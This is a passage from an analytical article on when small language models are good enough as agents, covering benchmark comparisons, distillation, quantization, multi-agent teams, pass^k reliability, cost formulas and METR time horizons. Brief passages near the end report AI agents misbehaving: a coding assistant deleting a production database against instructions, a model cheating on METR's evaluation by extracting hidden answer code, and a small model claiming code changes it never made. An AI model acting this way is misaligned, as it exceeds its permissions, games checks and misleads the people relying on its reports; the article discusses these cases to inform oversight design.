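The result on tau2-bench is the exception. On four of the seven tests, the 27B is the smallest model that matches the older one. It still cuts memory by a factor of almost nine, but it doesn't save arithmetic, because it uses all its parameters for every token and the older model uses only 22B.

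Gemma shows a similar pattern. According to Google DeepMind, the E4B beats Gemma 3 27B by 42.5% to 20.8% on AIME and by 42.2% to 16.2% on tau2-bench. The older model ran without thinking, so some of the gap comes from thinking rather than from better training in general. On MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge, the E4B leads by only 69.4% to 67.6%, and the E2B trails the older model by almost 8 points.

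Storing facts seems to require more parameters in a way that reasoning and tool use don't. Artificial Analysis scored Qwen3.5-4B at 27 on its general index of ability, up from 18 for Qwen3-4B-2507, but accuracy on its test of factual recall only went from 12.7% to 12.8%. This may matter little for an agent that can search for facts, but one that has to rely on its memory gains little from the newer generation.

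Scores on the same index rose by about 3 points for the two smallest Qwen3.5 models, 9 for the 4B and 15 for the 9B. New training methods may therefore help only models above a certain size. But the 9B's gain is probably inflated, because it was compared with Qwen3-VL-8B, which scored a point below the older 4B.

### Gains at a fixed size

The effect of training is easier to see when two models are the same size. In the model card for Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen compares it with the older Qwen3.6-27B on benchmarks including DeepSWE and SWE-bench Pro, which test coding agents, and QwenSWEBench, Qwen's own unpublished test of software engineering.

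| Test | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.8-27B | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 13.3% | 42.2% | 1.56 |
| QwenSWEBench | 49.3% | 79.0% | 1.35 |
| OSWorld-Verified | 63.9% | 84.3% | 1.11 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 83.9% | 90.3% | 0.58 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 63.4% | 73.0% | 0.45 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 53.5% | 61.7% | 0.34 |
| GPQA | 87.8% | 89.2% | 0.14 |

The gain on OSWorld-Verified, the desktop-computer test, is about twice the gain from tripling Qwen3.5's size from 9B to 27B. For someone who needs 40% on DeepSWE, a 27B model became large enough only in the next generation.

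Qwen ran both models on DeepSWE in the same harness, Claude Code, so the harness doesn't explain the rise. Longer thinking might explain part of it. Qwen3.8 thinks at its highest setting by default, and the model card doesn't list how many tokens either model used. In a discussion on Qwen's model page, one anonymous user calls the scores misleading for this reason, while another says the model is just better. Only a comparison at equal token counts could settle the disagreement.

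### Total and active parameters

A mixture-of-experts model can have far more parameters in total than it uses for each token. Gemma 4 26B A4B uses 3.8B parameters per token, fewer than the E4B's 4.5B, yet it scores 88.3% on AIME against the E4B's 42.5%, and 77.1% on LiveCodeBench against 52.0%.

Active parameters are counted per token, and the model picks a new set of experts for each token. Over an answer of several thousand tokens, it can use far more than 3.8B parameters. The E4B uses the same 4.5B parameters for every token, plus its lookup tables.

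We can estimate how large a dense Gemma 4 model would need to be to get the same score by interpolating linearly in log-odds between the neighbouring dense models. MRCR tests whether a model can find the right passages in a 128,000-token text.

| Test | 26B A4B | Dense size with the same score |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 88.3% | 28B |
| MMLU-Pro | 82.6% | 22B |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 77.1% | 21B |
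| Codeforces rating | 1718 | 13B |
| MRCR | 44.1% | 12B |
| tau2-bench | 68.2% | 12B |

The same calculation puts Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has 3B active parameters, at about 11B on VITA-Bench, 17B on LiveCodeBench and 24B on OSWorld-Verified. The equivalent dense size depends on the benchmark, so no fixed formula gives it from the active and total parameter counts. Both models do far better than their active parameters suggest, but nearly always worse than a dense model of the same total size would.

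The comparison with the E4B isn't a controlled experiment. The E4B's AIME score is unusually low for its size, and Google DeepMind hasn't said whether the two models had the same amount of training. Their designs also differ, though not always in the larger model's favour, since it has only 30 layers and the E4B has 42.

### Distillation

In distillation, a small model learns from the output of a larger one. It can train on the larger model's answers, or learn to match the probabilities the larger model assigns to every possible next token. Those probabilities carry more information than ordinary text, which contains only the token that came next.

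*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compared two ways of training a 32B Qwen base model. Reinforcement learning alone brought the model to 47.0% on the AIME 2024 math exam. Training it instead on about 800,000 examples prepared with the much larger DeepSeek-R1 model brought it to 72.6%. At this size, copying a stronger model's reasoning worked much better than trial and error.

That result is about mathematics, and a distilled model isn't necessarily a good agent. The distilled 4B model in Couch's coding test never called a tool.

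### Reinforcement learning on tool use

To train an agent by reinforcement learning, a developer lets the model attempt tasks in a simulated environment, such as a shop with a customer database. A program checks the final state of the database and rewards successful attempts, and training makes the actions in those attempts more likely. This could directly teach the model a step it leaves out. For example, a model that reads files but never edits them earns no reward until it happens to try an edit, and training then makes edits more likely.

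Qwen gives no scores for Qwen3.5 with and without this training. The closest available comparison is between two models from successive generations, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which both have a thinking mode, about the same number of active parameters, and a similar number of total parameters.

| Test | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench | 41.9% | 81.2% | 1.79 |
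| HMMT February 2025 | 63.1% | 89.0% | 1.55 |
| VITA-Bench | 14.1% | 31.9% | 1.05 |
| BFCL | 42.4% | 67.3% | 1.03 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 66.0% | 74.6% | 0.41 |
| MMLU-Pro | 80.9% | 85.3% | 0.31 |
| SuperGPQA | 56.8% | 63.4% | 0.28 |

Agent tasks and mathematics improved most, and knowledge least. We would expect this pattern if reinforcement learning caused most of the improvement, since it suits tasks whose results a program can check. LiveCodeBench fits this explanation less well, because a program can check its answers too, but the gain there was small. The new generation also had a new design and new training text, so the gains are at best an upper limit on what reinforcement learning contributed.

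### Thinking and running time

Thinking lets a small model spend more computation on a problem. In the file-system experiment by Mouseli and Moayedi, thinking cut an 8B agent's rate of forbidden actions to about a tenth.

The extra tokens can use up most of what a small model saves. Artificial Analysis counted 260 million output tokens for Qwen3.5-9B over its whole set of tests, and 98 million for the 27B. Producing a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, which gives

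9B: 2 × 9 × 10⁹ × 260 × 10⁶ = 4.7 × 10¹⁸ operations

27B: 2 × 27 × 10⁹ × 98 × 10⁶ = 5.3 × 10¹⁸ operations.

The 9B needs a third of the 27B's memory but almost 90% of its arithmetic, and still scores lower. The 4B used 240 million tokens, which took about 36% of the 27B's arithmetic. Turning thinking down doesn't always help. Qwen warns that on agent tasks it can cause more failures and retries, which may slow the whole job.

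Agents also get better results when they can work for longer. ByteDance Seed (2026), in *EdgeBench*, gave five leading models 134 difficult tasks, with feedback along the way and 12 hours for each attempt. The average of the best scores so far followed the curve

*S*(*t*) = *S*max / (1 + (*t*mid / *t*)^*β*),

where *t* is the running time, *S*max is the score that the curve approaches in the end, *t*mid is the time at which it gets halfway there, and *β* sets the steepness. Rearranging gives

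*S* / (*S*max − *S*) = (*t* / *t*mid)^*β*,

so each doubling of the time multiplies the ratio of points gained to points still within reach by the same factor. More time can't lift the average above *S*max. On single tasks, progress was much less regular, with long plateaus and sudden breakthroughs.

A company that stops its agents after an hour may therefore need a stronger model than a company that lets them run overnight. But ByteDance Seed tested only leading models, and a small model may benefit less from extra hours, especially if its earlier mistakes make new ones more likely.

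### Compression to fewer bits

Quantization rounds each parameter from the usual 16 bits to fewer, often 4, which leaves only 16 possible values. To limit the rounding error, the software typically divides the parameters into small groups and stores a separate scale for each.

Compression changes which model fits on a given computer. Artificial Analysis estimates that Qwen3.5-9B needs about 6 gigabytes of memory at 4 bits. The 4B model needs about 8 gigabytes at 16 bits, so the compressed 9B takes less memory.

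Rounding a model to 4 bits does little harm on an easy enough task. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, ran Qwen3.5-4B at 4 bits on a laptop and gave it the telecoms tasks from tau2-bench. It completed 94.7% of them, close to the 95.3% they measured for Qwen3.5-9B on a hosted service. They didn't test the 4B at full precision, but even a perfect score would have been only 5.3 points higher. Rounding could lower scores more on harder or longer tasks, because a small loss in accuracy at each step compounds.

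### The harness

The same compressed 4B model completed only 23.3% of the same telecoms tasks when Yang and Shi put it in a different harness, which divided the work among three copies of the model. An orchestrator made plans and talked to the customer, a database agent called the tools, and a policy advisor answered questions about the company's rules. The orchestrator had to write its plans in a fixed format, and the software couldn't read 56% of them. In 63% of conversations, the system used up its token allowance before finishing.

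A developer who saw only the second result would conclude that a 4B model is far too small for customer service. However, few harness changes will have this large an effect.

Tools are part of the harness too, and newer models seem to gain more from them. Qwen reports that a code tool raises Qwen3.8-27B's score on the visual puzzles in BabyVision from 65.7% to 85.6%, a gain of 1.13 in log-odds. Qwen3.5-27B gained only 0.41 from the same kind of tool.

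An agent's score can depend even on which model plays the simulated customer. Yang and Shi cite an experiment on an earlier version of the benchmark in which one agent's success rate in the shop rose from 67.0% to 75.9% when only that model changed. A gap of that size between two published scores may not reflect any difference between the agents.

### Can several weak agents replace a strong one?

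If a small model isn't reliable enough alone, a developer might try a team of them. In *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026), Kim, Gu and colleagues tested when teams help. They ran 260 configurations, combining six benchmarks, nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and five ways of organising the work. One way used a single agent. The other four used teams, whose members either worked separately until a final step joined their answers, debated as equals, took orders from an orchestrator, or took orders from an orchestrator and also talked to one another. The researchers kept prompts, tools and computing budgets the same throughout.

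The single agent's score was the best predictor of whether a team would help. Once that score passed about 45%, extra agents were unlikely to improve the result. Kim and colleagues checked this rule on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, and it was right for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark.

The preprint, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), shows where the 45% comes from. The fitted equation for a system's score includes the terms

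0.040 *A* − 0.236 *A* *P*,

where *A* stands for the number of agents on a logarithmic scale and *P* for the single agent's score, both measured in standard deviations from their averages. A larger team raises the predicted score only while 0.040 − 0.236 *P* is positive, so until *P* reaches 0.040 / 0.236 = 0.17. That is slightly above the average, at a score of about 45%.

The 95% interval for the 0.040 estimate runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the true crossing point could be well below or well above 45%. The evidence for the second term weakens once the analysis accounts for correlation between results on the same benchmark. Kim and colleagues call the threshold a practical selection rule rather than a universal principle.

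The averages for each benchmark show how much factors other than size matter. BrowseComp-Plus tests web research, WorkBench tests office tasks, and PlanCraft tests whether an agent can make objects in Minecraft.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Terminal-Bench | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Finance Agent | 35% | 63% | 55% |
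| SWE-bench Verified | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| PlanCraft | 57% | 35% | 17% |
| WorkBench | 63% | 66% | 56% |

Single agents scored about the same on the top three benchmarks, but only financial analysis gained much from teams. In that task, one agent could read the news while another searched company filings and a third looked at operations. In PlanCraft, each step depends on the one before. A single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and made the object, while a team used its budget on messages about who should do what. A low single-agent score leaves room for improvement, but a team can improve on it only if the task divides into parts.

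Yang and Shi then tested the 45% rule on customer service, which none of the six benchmarks covers. They used the three-part team described above, with six models and about 7,950 simulated conversations. Thirteen combinations of model and company passed their technical checks. The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of them and tied in one. Two of the single agents scored clearly below 45%, so the rule predicted that a team would do better, but their teams scored 13 and 22 points lower. With no limit on tokens, one of those teams matched its single agent but used 5.5 times as many tokens, and the other still scored 10 points lower.

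These teams were seriously handicapped because the orchestrator couldn't see the tool descriptions and the database agent made only about a quarter of the requested changes exactly as instructed. Yang and Shi developed a partial fix but didn't repeat the full experiment with it. Their results are therefore stronger evidence against this setup than against teams in general.

The same data allow a direct comparison between a team of weaker models and one stronger model from the same developer:

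| Company | GPT-5-nano team | GPT-5-mini alone | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite team | Gemini 3 Flash alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 45.3% | 74.7% | 62.7% | 80.7% |
| Shop | 44.7% | 76.0% | 41.3% | 80.0% |
| Telecoms | 19.3% | 77.3% | 12.0% | 91.3% |

The stronger model wins all six comparisons, by 18 to 79 points. Mixing strong and weak models doesn't easily close this gap. On BrowseComp-Plus, Kim and colleagues found that mixed teams under an orchestrator scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams of only the strong model. In mixed teams, the strong models seem more useful as workers than as the orchestrator.

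Some of the reported benefit of teams comes from making more model calls rather than from teamwork. A single model also improves if it can answer several times and take a vote. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) reviewed nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which a team beat a single answer from one model. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared when the single model could answer repeatedly. In one study, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time on average. A simple vote among five agents' first answers was right 74.7% of the time, but accuracy fell to 71.5% after the agents debated.

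A small calculation shows how that can happen. Suppose that in each round of debate a wrong agent changes to the right answer with probability *a*, and a right agent changes to a wrong one with probability *b*. If a share *p* of the agents is right, one round changes it by

(1 − *p*) *a* − *p* *b*,

which is negative once *p* exceeds *a* / (*a* + *b*). If *a* is 30% and *b* is 10%, the turning point is 75%. Agents that start at 60% rise to 66%, and agents that start at 90% fall to 84%. The calculation assumes that *a* and *b* stay the same however many agents are right, which is unrealistic, but it suggests why strong models may gain less from discussion than weak ones.

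Stronger models don't necessarily cooperate better, either. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two coding models did worse together than one alone. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, a study of groups of agents told to maximise their joint revenue, OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Explicit rules for working together roughly doubled the results of models that had failed through lack of skill.

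For a developer with only a small model, repeated attempts and a vote are better to try first than a team, if the answers can be compared. A team makes most sense when the task splits into separate parts.

### Do the gains carry over to real work?

Developers know the published benchmarks and can train on similar tasks, so a small model might match a larger one on those benchmarks but do worse elsewhere. The Qwen models give this some support. A 4B Qwen3.5 model beats the 235B Qwen3 model on tau2-bench but scores 19 points lower on LiveCodeBench.

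Qwen3.6-27B is another possible example. Alibaba Cloud reports that it scores 77.2% on SWE-bench Verified, just ahead of the 76.2% for Qwen3.5's 397B model. It scores 13.3% on DeepSWE. DeepSWE may be a harder benchmark, so the low score alone doesn't show that the model overfit SWE-bench Verified. A much higher DeepSWE score for the 397B model would be good evidence that the 27B did overfit, but Qwen's model card doesn't include one.

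Qwen's comparison of Qwen3.8-27B with Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model by reputation, also has mixed results. The 27B leads by 15 points on QwenSWEBench, Qwen's own test, but trails by about 5 on Terminal-Bench and on NL2Repo-Bench, where the model has to write a whole software project. It also leads by 12 points on OSWorld-Verified and 20 on AndroidWorld, so a user on the model page is wrong to say that it wins only on Alibaba's tests. QwenSWEBench is unpublished, which would normally make it better evidence than a public test, but less so here because Qwen wrote it.

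Outside testers have confirmed some of the scores. Yang and Shi's results for Qwen3.5-9B on the three parts of tau2-bench average 83.5%, compared with Qwen's own 79.1%, although they used a different model as the customer and only some of the tasks. So Qwen's high score didn't come from a favourable test setup, though Qwen may have trained the model on similar conversations. The compressed 4B model beat GPT-5-mini by 17 points on the telecoms tasks, yet by Qwen's figures it is 25 points behind GPT-5-mini on LiveCodeBench.

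The best evidence that small models have improved outside the standard benchmarks is Couch's coding task, which he wrote himself. The small models that now pass it do better than some larger ones did nine months earlier, but it is a single, simple task. A stronger test would give new, unpublished jobs of several kinds to a recent small model and an older large one with the same benchmark scores.

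## When is an agent reliable enough to use?

The success rate an agent needs to be worth using depends on the value of a success, the loss from a failure that nobody notices, and the cost of running the agent and checking its work. An agent that succeeds half the time can be worth running if its mistakes do little damage. Expensive mistakes can make an agent lose money even if it succeeds nine times in ten.

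### The break-even rate

Let *V* be the value of a success, *L* the loss from an undetected failure, and *c* the cost of running the agent and checking the result. An agent with success rate *p* earns an average of

*pV* − (1 − *p*)*L* − *c*

per task. This is positive when

*p* > (*c* + *L*) / (*V* + *L*).

Suppose a company gains 20 dollars from each success and spends 1 dollar on each run. If the agent files incoming letters, a misfiled one might waste 5 dollars of somebody's time, and the agent is profitable when its success rate is above 6/25, or 24%. If the agent pays suppliers' bills and a wrong payment costs 200 dollars, the success rate must be above 201/220, or about 91%. An agent with an 80% success rate would earn an average of 14 dollars per letter but lose an average of 25 dollars per bill.

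*V* is the gain over whatever the company would do otherwise. If a clerk could do the same job for 8 dollars, a success saves only 8 dollars, and the required rates rise to 46% and 97%.

*L* is harder to estimate because it is an average over all undetected failures, including rare disasters. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most agent failures are benign but some are catastrophic. Suppose 19 out of 20 filing mistakes cost 5 dollars each, but one in 20 loses a legal notice and costs 2,000 dollars. The average loss is then about 105 dollars, and the required rate is 85% instead of 24%. A tester who looked at ten failures would have a 60% chance of seeing only 5-dollar mistakes.

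The success rate also varies between kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents at OpenAI succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. An average over both kinds of work would be a poor guide to either. Both would clear the 24% bar for the filing company's 5-dollar loss, though coding only barely, and neither would clear the bar for a 200-dollar loss.

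### Average success and consistency

Two agents with the same average success rate can differ in how predictably they fail. Suppose each succeeds 80% of the time over ten tasks. The first always solves the same eight tasks and always fails the other two, while the second has an 80% chance of solving each task on every attempt. The first is easier to work with, because once a company knows which two tasks the agent fails, it can give those tasks to a person.

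Pass^k measures reliability as the chance that all *k* attempts at a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. If the attempts at a task are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance for that task is *p*^*k*. The more familiar pass@k is the chance that at least one of the *k* attempts succeeds.

| Agent | One attempt | All 4 succeed | All 8 succeed | At least 1 of 4 succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
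| Always solves the same eight tasks | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Solves any task 80% of the time | 80% | 41% | 17% | 99.8% |

The measure that matters depends on the use. A programmer who can recognise a working program may be happy with one success in four attempts, but a shop that handles the same kind of refund every day needs every refund to be right.

Estimating pass^k takes repeated runs. If a model passes *s* of *n* runs of a task, the share of possible groups of *k* runs in which every run passed is

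C(*s*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. Granite 4.2 8B, which passed eight of ten runs on Couch's coding task, has an estimated pass^4 of 70/210, or 33%. Raising the observed 80% to the fourth power gives 41%, which tends to be too high with so few runs.

Real agents fall between the two invented ones. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on software tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had been an independent coin toss, it would have passed six out of six on fewer than 2% of the tasks. Whether GPT-5 succeeds therefore depends heavily on the task, but on about a third of the tasks, one success doesn't guarantee another.

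### Does consistency improve as fast as accuracy?

Consistency has improved more slowly than accuracy. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model made five attempts at each of 165 tasks from GAIA, the test for general assistants, and 26 airline tasks from tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in them.

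The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random and changed the format of the tools' data. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was. Their overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness to these changes, and how well the stated confidence matched the results. Over 24 months of releases, the score rose moderately on tau-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, although accuracy rose a lot.

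All the models were inconsistent, often failing tasks they had solved on another run. They tended to use the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. The amount of computation also varied widely between runs, especially on GAIA, so a company can't be sure of *c* either. Most models coped well with failing tools. Many did worse when the request was worded differently, which happens more often in customer service than tool failures do.

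The comparison between old and new models isn't quite even. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how random the word choice is, to zero wherever they could. Reasoning models don't let users change it, so they ran at their usual settings. That may make the newer models look less consistent, although reasoning models were still generally more reliable than similar models without reasoning.

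Larger models were generally more robust, better at judging their chances of success and less likely to break rules. Smaller models, however, were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model can solve a problem in more ways, so its runs vary more. These models are closed, so they can only be ranked roughly by size, with Claude 3.5 Haiku below Claude Opus 4.5, for example.

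Part of the reversal may come from the measure. For a task that an agent solves in a share *p* of its runs, the outcome part of the consistency score is

(2*p* − 1)²,

which is 1 if the agent always succeeds and also if it always fails. A model that improves from 10% to 50% on every task falls from 0.64 to 0, even though it has become much more useful. If it then reaches 90%, it returns to 0.64. A small model can therefore earn a high consistency score by failing the same tasks every time. With pass^4, the same three models would score 0.01%, 6% and 66%.

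The finding about size is therefore weaker than the finding that reliability lags behind accuracy. It would help if developers published pass^k for several sizes of one open-weight family, since pass^k rises when success on any task rises. Until they do, someone choosing between two sizes can't infer consistency from a single average score.

### The cost of a good result

Failures also raise the price of the results that succeed. In Tessl's comparison of two Nemotron models, the 30B cost 0.040 dollars per task and scored 75 or more on 11% of tasks when it had a written guide to the job. The 120B cost 0.083 dollars and did so on 40%. If a company reruns a model until it gets a good result, and each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, it needs 1/*q* attempts on average. The average cost is then

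30B: 0.040 / 0.11 = 0.36 dollars

120B: 0.083 / 0.40 = 0.21 dollars.

Each good result therefore costs about 75% more from the 30B.

Which model costs less per good result depends on what counts as good. Tessl argues that the 30B can end up more expensive because 38% of its runs scored below 25, compared with 22% for the 120B. But those failures alone don't make it more expensive. If every run that scored at least 25 is usable, the 30B costs 0.065 dollars per usable result and the 120B costs 0.106. The 30B's price is 48% of the 120B's, so it is cheaper per usable result whenever its success rate is more than 48% of the 120B's.

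A company could also try the 30B first and use the 120B only for the tasks it fails. This costs less than using the 120B alone if the 30B succeeds on more than 48% of tasks. The 30B would usually fail at a job that needs 75 points. At a job that needs only 25, it succeeds 62% of the time, and trying it first lowers the average cost per task from $0.083 to about $0.072.

These sums assume that retries are independent, meaning that a model that fails a task has the same chance of success on the next attempt. Tessl ran each model only once per task with the guide, so its data can't be used to check this. At the other extreme, the 30B might always do well on the same 11% of tasks and never on the rest. A company that ran every task once would still pay an average of 0.36 dollars per good result, but it could retry the other 89% forever without getting one. On one task involving the payment company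 Stripe, the guide raised the 120B's score from zero to perfect but left the 30B's at zero, which suggests that some tasks may be beyond the smaller model's ability.

The other assumption is that telling a good result from a bad one is free. If each check costs $1, perhaps a minute or two of a programmer's time, a good result costs $9.45 from the 30B and $2.71 from the 120B, and the cost of running the models hardly matters. Even if 25 points are enough, the 120B is cheaper once a check costs more than about 13 cents. A small model therefore makes the most sense when a program can check its work.

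### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizons combine success rates with task length. METR pays skilled professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and uses the typical time of those who succeed as the length of the task. Agents then attempt the same tasks several times each. For each agent, METR fits the curve

success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*),

where *t* is the time a person needs and *β* sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is *h*. METR (2026), in a review of its method from March, gives the 80% horizon as

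*h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*).

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives GPT-5's 50% horizon as 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon as 25 minutes, based on METR's results. These give a *β* of about 0.8. At the 91% needed for paying bills, the same curve gives a horizon of about eight minutes. METR doesn't publish horizons for success rates that high. To measure a 99% horizon, it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

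The latest figures are much higher. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It estimates that these horizons double about every 3.6 months. If success falls with task length as it did for GPT-5, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have an 80% horizon of about five hours.

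The trend in time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons with different assumptions about how long the tasks take people. A systematic error in those times as large as the differences between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but no version of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%.

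The shape of the curve also matters. When METR replaced Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with perfect scores, the model's 80% horizon almost doubled to more than 2 hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the new results were strictly better. Opus 4.6 had failed a few very easy tasks, and the curve can fit such failures only by sloping more gently, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. For users who need high reliability, occasional failures on easy tasks therefore matter more than the 50% horizon suggests.

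Increasing the time horizon by the same factor is harder at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty for the AI systems barely changed for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long, then rose steadily with length. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

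### From METR's tasks to real work

In a 50% horizon of 27 hours, the hours are the time a person would need for the tasks, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person. METR's tasks are also self-contained, with clear criteria for success, and METR compares them to what a new hire or a freelancer could do without knowing the project. The horizon therefore doesn't mean that an agent can do half of everything that takes an employee three or four days.

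Work with less clear criteria is harder for the models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked the models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

Results from inside OpenAI suggest much shorter horizons in daily work. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed without help 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. In March, the figures were 23% and 13%. The mix of tasks changed, so some of the rise may come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate.

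If most tasks are near the middle of their range, METR's curve can fit both October figures, giving a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. This is a rough estimate from two points, but the 80% horizon is close to the 12 minutes implied by the figures in Naam (2026), *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Naam calculates that, at 80% success, METR-style estimates for the same models are 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the horizon inside Google.

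Naam's ratios compare two kinds of estimate. He got the METR-style horizons by converting scores on a general index of AI ability, not from METR's own tests of those models. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that no agent could complete, such as those that need a password the agent doesn't have. If 15% of delegated tasks are like that, an agent must complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. But researchers presumably delegate the work they expect agents to do well, which would make the real horizon look longer. The exact ratio is doubtful, but the gap is too large to ignore when choosing an agent.

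An employer's standard can be higher still. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for employees, including the two strongest models on Epoch's own index.

### Tests, permissions and human review

A company can lower the required success rate without a better model. If checks catch a share *d* of the failures, and a caught failure costs nothing more than the run and the check, using the agent pays when

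*p* > (*c* + (1 − *d*)*L*) / (*V* + (1 − *d*)*L*).

Here are some invented arrangements for the agent that pays bills, with a success still worth 20 dollars:

| Arrangement | Failures caught | Loss from an uncaught failure | Cost per task | Required success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0% | 200 | 1 | 91% |
| Automatic tests | 90% | 200 | 1 | 53% |
| Better automatic tests | 99% | 200 | 1 | 14% |
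| A spending limit | 0% | 20 | 1 | 53% |
| Tests and a spending limit | 90% | 20 | 1 | 14% |
| Quick human review | 95% | 200 | 6 | 53% |
| Thorough human review | 99% | 200 | 16 | 82% |

Tests reduce the number of failures that get through, and permissions reduce the damage each one can do. Only the product (1 − *d*)*L* matters in the formula, so catching nine failures in ten lowers the required rate as much as cutting the loss to a tenth.

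Permissions are especially useful against rare disasters, which a tester may never see, but the software has to enforce them. Rabanser and colleagues mention a Replit coding assistant that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. If the assistant's account had lacked permission to delete the database, the same mistake would have done little harm.

Imperfect coding assistants have become widely useful because a programmer approves each change before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent with a 90% success rate and unpredictable failures may be a good assistant but unacceptable on its own. But review takes time. In the table, the thorough reviewer catches more mistakes than the quick one but takes so long that the required rate rises from 53% to 82%. An agent saves no work if checking its result takes as much work as producing it.

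Review would cost less if an agent could reliably flag the results most likely to be wrong. Suppose that an agent pays 70% of bills correctly, but the bills fall into two equal groups, with success rates of 98% and 42%. Using the agent for all of them loses $47 per bill, while using it only for the first group earns $14.60 per bill. To do that, a company needs a way to tell the groups apart. Rabanser and colleagues measured how often an agent gave a higher confidence rating to a success than to a failure. Recent models generally did better on this measure on tau-bench, but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse. An agent's stated confidence can therefore help with some kinds of work, but a company should test it on its own tasks first.

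Automatic tests can also miss failures when the agent finds a way around them. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated runs in which the model cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. A company whose tests accept such work will overestimate how many failures it catches.

False reports of success are the costly failures because nobody looks for a mistake that someone could have fixed. An agent that stops and reports that it couldn't find the right invoice has wasted a dollar, while one that pays the wrong supplier and reports success has cost $200. Granite 4.2 3B usually reported making a code change that it had never attempted, which would have been a much smaller problem if it had reported the failure.

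An agent that reports its failures can be worth more than one that succeeds much more often. Suppose one agent pays 70% of bills correctly and flags nine out of ten of its failures, while another pays 90% correctly but always reports success. With no other checks, the first earns an average of 7 dollars per bill and the second loses 3. A buyer who compared only their success rates would choose the second. Testers need no extra runs to count how often an agent claims success after failing, since they already have both its final message and the true result.

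## Can a threshold be predicted before the larger model is built?

Developers can predict a larger model's score fairly well once their smaller models succeed at the task some of the time. When every smaller model still scores close to zero, predictions of how large a model must be to do the task are much less reliable.

### Predicting in two stages

Training loss is easier to predict than success on a task, so forecasters often predict a loss first and then convert it into a score. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues used this method in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) to forecast the multiple-choice scores of a 7B model trained on 4 trillion tokens and a 13B model trained on 5 trillion. They trained 16 small models, from 190M to 1.3B parameters, with about 1% of the compute used for the two large models.

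The first stage predicts the task loss, which is high when a model gives the text of the correct answer a low probability. They fitted

*L* = *A* / *N*^*α* + *B* / *D*^*β* + *E*,

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens and the other letters are constants found from the small models. The second stage converts that loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve,

accuracy = *b* + *a* / (1 + e^(*k*(*L* − *L*₀))),

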